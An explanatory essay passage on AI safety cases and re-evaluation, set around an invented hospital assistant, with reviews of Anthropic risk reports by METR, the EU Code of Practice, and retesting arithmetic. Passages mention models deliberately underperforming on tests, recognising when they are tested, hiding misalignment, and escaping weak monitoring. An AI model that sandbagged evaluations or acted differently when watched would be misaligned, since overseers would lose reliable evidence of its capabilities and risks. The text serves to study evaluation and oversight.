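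The analogy is limited because a steering chip has a defined job, so its maker can list the signals it will receive, whereas nobody can list everything patients will type. Rewording a system prompt can also change a model's behaviour in ways its developer didn't foresee. An installer who has confirmed every listed condition has therefore ruled out only the known mismatches, and still needs to test the finished product.

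The information is also spread across organisations that have reasons not to share it. A hospital can't find out by itself whether the model trained on cases like those in the safety tests, although this determines how far a low failure rate can be trusted. Even specialist evaluators struggle to publish what they learn. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got extensive access to assess how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors speed up their own work.

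That concern is legitimate, but withholding the data leaves the installer with a conclusion and no way to check whether it applies. A partial solution is for an outside reviewer to confirm specific conditions without publishing the data behind them. For example, a reviewer the hospital trusts could search the training data for cases like the safety tests and report what they found.

### Declaring assumptions before relying on them

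Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose making this kind of disclosure compulsory. Developers who rely on evaluations to show that a model is safe would have to publish and justify the assumptions behind them, and outside experts would review the justifications. Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions for models that already exist. They think developers might be able to justify these when the risk is people misusing the model, but that this is much less likely when the risk is the model acting on its own.

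| Assumption | Misuse by people | A model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers considered every way the model could cause serious harm | Possible if they can find everything that attackers could find | Much harder, because the model may notice ways that people don't |
| A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task | Possible with enough expert knowledge | Unclear, because the model may find a route that doesn't need the tested skill |
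| Testers got the model's best performance | Possible if testers have more access than users | Unclear, because the model may deliberately underperform |

They add seven assumptions for forecasts about future models. One is that warning signs appear before the dangerous abilities do, and another is that the gap between them is large enough for testers to notice. They argue that nobody can currently justify either rigorously.

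If the assumptions aren't justified, they say, the results support no inference about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. They would still run the tests, because a bad result is informative, but a good result would no longer count as an argument for safety.

Their enforcement rule is more controversial. Regulators could stop development, and some deployments, if a developer's justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Since they also believe that several of the assumptions can't currently be justified for autonomous models, the rule would probably halt work on the most capable models immediately. Someone who thinks that goes too far can still accept the duty to disclose. For a product like the hospital assistant, a milder consequence would be to narrow the claim until its assumptions can be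 justified.

Each declared assumption should be specific enough to check. For example, a pharmacist can test the assumption that "no more than half of the hospital's medication questions involve several medicines" by counting messages in the log. The developer should also say who will check each assumption, when, and what happens if it is false.

### Are safety cases any good?

Safety cases spread partly because of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies in industries such as energy and transport had mostly shown safety by following design rules, and critics argued that this didn't encourage them to assess their systems comprehensively. Buhl and colleagues see two main benefits for AI. Reviewers can more easily spot what is missing when the argument is explicit, and developers can use whatever methods suit the system, which matters when the technology changes quickly. They acknowledge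 little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In their view, AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines too, for example by simulating bird strikes, but an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. A proper safety case starts before development and continues until the system is retired.

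AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their use in other industries, which is itself an inference from one setting to another. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this justification only works if the AI version keeps the methods those industries use, and they think it does not.

Feakins and colleagues use the same distinction to answer other critics. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues objected that, under British military standards from 1997, testing can stop once it confirms a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues respond that the Ministry of Defence has extensive requirements for managing systems after release,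 and that continuing to evaluate safety is among the field's most basic principles.

These replies defend safety cases as engineers intend them, so they offer little reassurance if AI developers write a different sort. Feakins and colleagues themselves warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A developer with a release date has an incentive to look for favourable evidence. Drawing the argument as a diagram doesn't remove that incentive, though a reviewer who can reject the case might.

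Ajeya Cotra of METR raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore recommends that outside investigators spend less effort on checking structured safety cases and more on forming hypotheses, testing them and publishing the evidence. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and readers could judge whether the evaluators were competent.

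This is convincing for loss of control, where nobody has a settled way to measure the risk. It applies less to the hospital, which can define harmful replies and count them. The two approaches are also compatible, since a reviewer can't assess a safety case without the evidence that Cotra wants published.

### METR's verdict on a real claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. It supports this with eight claims that combine several kinds of argument. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm.

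Some of this reasoning relies on evidence from other settings. For example, one claim is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This requires the current models to resemble the earlier ones in the relevant ways. Anthropic's list of limitations includes two reasons they might not: abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

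In October, METR responded with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

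METR accepted the conclusion largely on an inability argument, which limits how far its agreement carries over. If the next model is much more capable, or the same model gets tools that make up for what it lacks, METR's main reason for agreeing no longer holds, even if the safeguards and training stay the same.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The effect of this on the evidence is easy to underestimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment reports "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If it would also report "low" 80% of the time when the risk is high, a report of "low" reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 8.6%. If it would miss a high risk just 10% of the time, the same report reduces the chance to 1.2%. (These figures are invented, and nobody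 knows the real ones for Anthropic's methods.)

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

METR had reached a similarly mixed judgment in May about a section of Anthropic's February report, which covered whether its models could automate research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating this work was very low, but found that the report didn't establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of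 the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed again that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reporting only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would leave this out. A reviewer should therefore report separately whether the claim is probably true and whether the developer's evidence establishes it. When the answers differ, the reviewer should limit the claim to what is covered by the evidence that persuaded them. For example, if METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 are the reason to believe a claim, the claim covers only the model and the tasks in those tests.

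Developers can also write an expiry condition into the claim. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompts and scaffolds, plus some additional training, and requires a new safety case once the system exceeds these allowances. Similarly, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A boundary like this can be in the wrong place, but with it readers at least know when to stop relying on the old result.

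### Three ways to word the hospital's claim

The hospital developer has 10,000 text-only tests with adults in English and a message log in which 40% of the hospital's requests are about medication. Here are three claims the developer might make with this evidence.

| | Too broad | Defensible | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The assistant is safe for hospital use and fails on only 0.29% of requests." | "At this hospital, fewer than 10% of the assistant's drafts will contain a harmful error before staff check them." | "The assistant can answer patients directly, with a failure rate of at most 1.5%." |
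| Configuration | Not stated | The tested model and system prompt, without tools; a nurse checks and sends every reply, and a pharmacist approves every dose | The same model with tools that read records and send messages; staff check only some messages |
| Users | Not stated | Adult patients who write in English about their own care | All patients and their relatives, in any language |
| Period | Not stated | Three months from launch, or until the model or system prompt changes | As long as the service runs |
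| Evidence | 29 failures in 10,000 tests | The same tests, reweighted to the hospital's mix of requests, which gives 0.86% | The same tests, none of which involved the tools, children or other languages |
| Assumptions | Nothing relevant differs between the tests and the hospital | Medication questions are less than eight times as risky as in the tests; routine questions are about as risky; the assistant doesn't behave much worse in live use | The tools add no new failures, and untested users get equally safe replies |
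| Remaining uncertainty | Not stated | 0.6% to 1.3% from sampling alone; about 1.5% if half the medication questions involve several medicines; unknown how many errors staff will miss | The failure rate with the tools could be anywhere from 0% to 100% |

The number in the broad claim is accurate for the test's mix of requests, which makes the claim more misleading. Correcting the figure to 0.86% would help, but a reader still couldn't tell which version of the assistant or whose messages it applies to.

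The defensible claim has a large margin. The overall failure rate would reach 10% only if medication questions were about 12 times as risky at the hospital as in the test, or about eight times if their true failure rate in the test was at the top of its confidence interval. A pharmacist who can't say whether the hospital's questions are 1.8 times as risky as the test's may still be confident that they aren't eight times as risky. The margin also allows for a moderate difference between tests and live use, though nobody has measured that difference for this assistant.

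This claim covers drafts, but patients receive the replies that staff send. Suppose 400 of the hospital's 500 daily messages fall within the scope. At failure rates between 0.86% and 1.46%, staff would see three to six harmful drafts a day. If they miss one in ten, a harmful reply would reach a patient every two or three days. The hospital should estimate the actual miss rate before launch by having nurses and pharmacists check a batch of drafts that contains planted errors. If they catch 57 of 60 errors, they miss about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 14%. That result would need its own claim and limits, because staff who know they are being tested may read more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift.

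The developer should refuse to make the third claim, even though it might be true. The existing tests can't establish the failure rate when the tools are in use, and they provide no information about children. A caveat such as "results may vary with tools and patient groups" wouldn't fix this, because the hospital would still read 1.5% as an estimate, which the developer has no evidence for.

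## Changes that call for new tests

AI products change constantly, and few developers can repeat every test each time. A developer can write that a claim holds "until the model or system prompt changes", but still needs a rule for which changes are large enough to make old evidence unreliable. US device regulators, the EU and the leading AI developers have each written such rules, which differ in what triggers a new test and who decides.

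### Medical devices: approving the test in advance

A company generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it significantly modifies a medical device on the US market. This is a burden for makers of AI products, who may want to retrain them every few months. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a maker can avoid repeated submissions by including a *predetermined change control plan* in its original submission. The plan describes future changes, and the FDA reviews them along with the device.

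The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part of the plan | What it describes | Example for a sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications | What the maker intends to change | Retune the model once a year on each hospital's own patients |
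| Methodology | How the maker will develop, validate and introduce the change | Test it on 200 later sepsis cases; keep the old version if sensitivity falls by more than 5 points |
| Impact assessment | What the change could do to safety and effectiveness | Retuning might raise more false alerts for older patients, so the test reports their results separately |

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can introduce the changes the plan describes without a new submission. Any other change, such as adding doctors' notes as an input, falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if the change is significant. Planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so the maker couldn't use a plan to turn a sepsis alarm into a test for heart attacks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance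 includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers decide whether a change needs a new submission.

Under such a plan, the FDA approves in advance the test that the new version has to pass, so nobody has to assume that the old version's results still hold. This works well when the maker can foresee both the change and how it might go wrong, as with retuning a sepsis model. It works less well for replacing the language model inside an assistant, because the maker would have to decide what to test for before seeing how the new model behaves.

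### When the EU lets one model vouch for another

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

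The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the rules on reusing evidence. Its drafters expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The chapter covers "systemic" risks, such as helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. It therefore wouldn't cover the hospital assistant's wrong doses, but it addresses the same problem of deciding when an old assessment still applies.

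Providers don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. They can also skip some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. A safe reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

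The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight tests of general and dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
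- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

This is a one-sided equivalence test, since a less capable model passes however large the difference is. The provider has to compare every score separately, so a fall on one test can't hide a rise on another, as it did in the averages from Gringras's scaffold experiments. But low capability scores mainly support an inability argument. A model could score lower on every capability test and still ignore instructions more often. The Code addresses this only through the condition about known differences, which gives little protection if nobody has measured the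 behaviour.

The exemption for older models is also hard to justify as a matter of evidence, because a model could have been on the market before the chapter's publication without being thoroughly tested. The provider must still have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable, but the absence of such grounds is much weaker evidence than a full assessment.

### Testing the expected product and updating the report

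The Code treats the same model with different tools as different versions, and comparisons must be between single versions. A provider therefore can't use a reference model without tools to show that a version with tools is safe unless it also considers what the tools add.

When providers run full evaluations, they have to match the scaffolds and tools they expect people to use with the model. These include integrations they plan or are considering, and integrations they know people use with similar models, unless they can rule out similar use of their own model. They also have to match the skill of people who might misuse the model. A provider that expects hospitals to connect its model to patient records can't rely only on tests of the model as a plain chatbot.

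The Code also requires evaluations to have external validity. Providers may show this by, for example, documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A list of these differences covers only what Pearl and Bareinboim call threats, so the provider still needs a reason to think the result holds despite them.

Before releasing a model, the provider gives the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its risks and names foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include:

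- one of the named conditions has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, behaviour or *affordances* (what its setup allows it to do) have changed materially, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer;
- its use or its integration into other products has changed materially;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved it or a similar model;
- new developments have materially undermined the external validity of the tests.

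If the provider deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time". Providers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Much of this depends on the word "materially", which the Code doesn't define with a number. Providers also judge how large a "negligible" margin of error is. They choose when to run the lighter tests that the Code requires between full assessments, and have to justify that choice. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because adding a calculator shouldn't have the same consequences as adding a tool that controls laboratory equipment. But the company that decides whether a change is material also has to delay the release if it is.

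### OpenAI's triggers and Anthropic's calendar

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is voluntary, and Anthropic says separate documents will cover legal requirements that go beyond it. The table therefore compares the commitments in these two documents, and the companies may do more.

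| Change | EU Code | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | Update if the change is material | Update if capabilities change materially | Separate analysis if a newly released model is significantly more capable than those already analysed |
| New tools | Update if the change is material | Not named | Not named |
| More computing power per answer | Update if the change is material | Not named | Not named |
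| New integrations | Update if the change is material | Update if integration into OpenAI's own systems materially increases risk | Not named |
| Serious incident | Update if it undermines the justification | The same | Not named |
| Time alone | Update every six months, with exceptions | Decide every six months whether to update | New report every three to six months |

OpenAI's list is only a set of examples, and the general rule behind it is close to the Code's. The two six-month rules differ more. The Code lets a provider skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances haven't changed, while OpenAI's exception mentions only material changes in capabilities. If a model got a new tool but was otherwise the same, the Code's exception wouldn't apply, but OpenAI's might. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests after releasing an updated model or when it suspects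 that a model's risk has changed, whereas the Code requires providers to run them at the trigger points they have set.

Anthropic mainly publishes its risk analyses on a regular schedule. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Wider use by staff could meet the second condition even if the model's weights stay the same, but the policy doesn't list wider access as a trigger.

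With a fixed schedule, a new report comes due even if nobody has recognised a change as important. But the latest report can be about seven months out of date, because it can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. An event-based rule can prompt a report sooner, but only if someone notices the event and judges it material. A developer would do better to use both a fixed schedule and an event-based rule.

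Neither policy requires new tests just because a scaffold improves. But OpenAI treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what people may get a model to do, because scaffolds and prompting methods improve, so a model's past failure at a dangerous task is weak evidence that it still can't do it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September that further evaluations had led the company to place its Astra model in the highest cybersecurity risk category. The company had earlier said only that Astra might reach that level. The classification describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so it depends on more than the model's weights.

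### Five changes to the hospital assistant

The hospital can respond to a change in four ways. It can *reuse* a result if nothing that affects the failure has changed. It can *reweight* the result if only the mix of cases has changed and the tests covered every kind of case. If the old and new versions can fail in the same ways, it can *test the difference* by giving both the same requests. If the change creates new kinds of failure or removes a safeguard, it has to *test afresh*.

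Suppose the hospital has accepted the developer's defensible claim that fewer than 10% of the 400 drafts nurses check each day will contain a harmful error. That claim covers only adults writing in English and an assistant without tools.

| Change | Response | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can also write in Spanish | Test the difference | There are no Spanish tests to reweight, but the hospital can compare matched requests in the two languages |
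| The assistant can read records and send messages | Test afresh | It could now expose a patient's records or message the wrong person, which the old tests couldn't detect |
| The supplier updates the model | Test the difference | Both versions can give wrong advice, but the old results don't show whether the new one does so more often |
| The assistant answers some patients without a nurse | Test afresh, then release in stages | Errors that a nurse used to catch now reach patients |
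| Ten times as many patients use it | Reuse the failure rates for similar patients; reweight if the mix changes | More users don't by themselves make a reply worse, but they increase the number of failures and the nurses' workload |

**New language.** The Spanish test can be small because the claim has a large margin. If the assistant fails on 6 of 300 Spanish requests that match the hospital's mix, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.7% to 4.3%, well below 10%. The hospital also has to confirm that every shift has a nurse who reads Spanish, since the claim depends on someone checking the drafts.

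**New tool.** The old results remain a baseline for wrong advice, so the new tests should focus on what only the new version can do. If the tool could only look up the hospital's opening hours, the developer could test much less, because a wrong answer would do little damage and the tool couldn't reveal anyone's records. The developer would still need to check that adding the tool didn't change the answers to medical questions.

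**Model update.** The supplier has to keep the old version running until the test is finished. The hospital can't count on learning about an update from the EU report, because providers send the full report to the AI Office and don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

**More autonomy.** At a failure rate of 0.86%, the assistant produces 3.4 harmful drafts a day. Nurses now catch most of them. Without that review, all of them would reach patients, even though the drafts are no worse. The assistant may also have to handle longer exchanges that nurses used to take over. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited group of staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new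 tests. A hospital assistant has a much narrower job, but tests of single replies would also miss failures that arise only in longer exchanges.

**Ten times the users.** If the new patients ask the same kinds of question, the failure rate stays at 0.86% and harmful drafts rise from 3.4 to 34 a day. If they are older and half of their requests are about medication, the reweighted rate for these patients is

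0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%

If all 4,000 daily drafts had this mix, 42 of them would be harmful. The hospital can calculate this without new tests if medication questions are no harder than before. But it should retest how many errors the nurses catch, because a nurse with ten times as many drafts to read may miss more of them. Very rare failures also become more important. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 drafts would take an average of about eight months to appear at the old volume, but 25 days at the new one.

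### How often to retest

More frequent testing can make each test worse. Anthropic's policy originally required a comprehensive assessment every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. Anthropic (2026) also reports that it finished one round three days late and that the delay produced higher-quality evaluations. A company has an interest in testing less often, so its account deserves some caution, but the time pressure is plausible. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most methods, so a company that did this for every monthly update would be testing almost continuously.

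Monitoring a product in use can catch some problems between tests, but it also costs money. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead.

For the hospital, the cost of testing an update depends mostly on the margin. If both versions get the same requests and turn out to fail equally often, the number of requests needed is roughly

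n = (1.645 / margin)² × d

where d is the share of requests on which exactly one version fails, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a 90% confidence interval. Suppose each version fails on 0.86% of requests and half of those failures are on the same requests, which makes d 0.86% as well. A margin of 0.2 percentage points then requires about 5,800 requests, roughly half as many as with independent samples. A margin of 0.5 points requires about 930. If the old replies already have scores and a reviewer needs three minutes for each new reply, the larger test takes 290 hours and the smaller one 47.

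The smaller test is enough while nurses check every draft, because the hospital's limit is 10%. It wouldn't be enough for an assistant that answers patients directly under a limit of 1.5%, where the margin is only 0.64 percentage points.

Skipping the test could have much worse consequences. If an update doubled the failure rate on medication questions from 2% to 4%, the overall rate would rise to 1.66%, and the assistant would produce 3.2 extra harmful drafts a day, or about 580 in six months. If nurses missed one in ten, about 58 would reach patients. A test of 930 medication requests would probably reveal the doubling, because the number of failures would rise from about 19 to about 37. The test would take one reviewer just over a week.

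The hospital should always compare a new version with the last fully tested one. If it compares each version only with the one before, six updates could each raise the failure rate by 0.5 points and still pass, leaving the rate 3 points higher than that of the version in the original claim. The Code partly guards against this by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full assessment.

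The hospital and developer can write this down before launch, much as a device maker does in a change control plan. They could run the 930 medication requests after every change to the model, prompt or scaffold, and run a larger test if the result is worse than the agreed margin allows. They should also set a maximum age for the evidence, perhaps a year, because patients' questions and medicines change even when the software doesn't. Until a new version passes, the hospital keeps using the old one, or has nurses write the replies if the supplier has withdrawn the old version.
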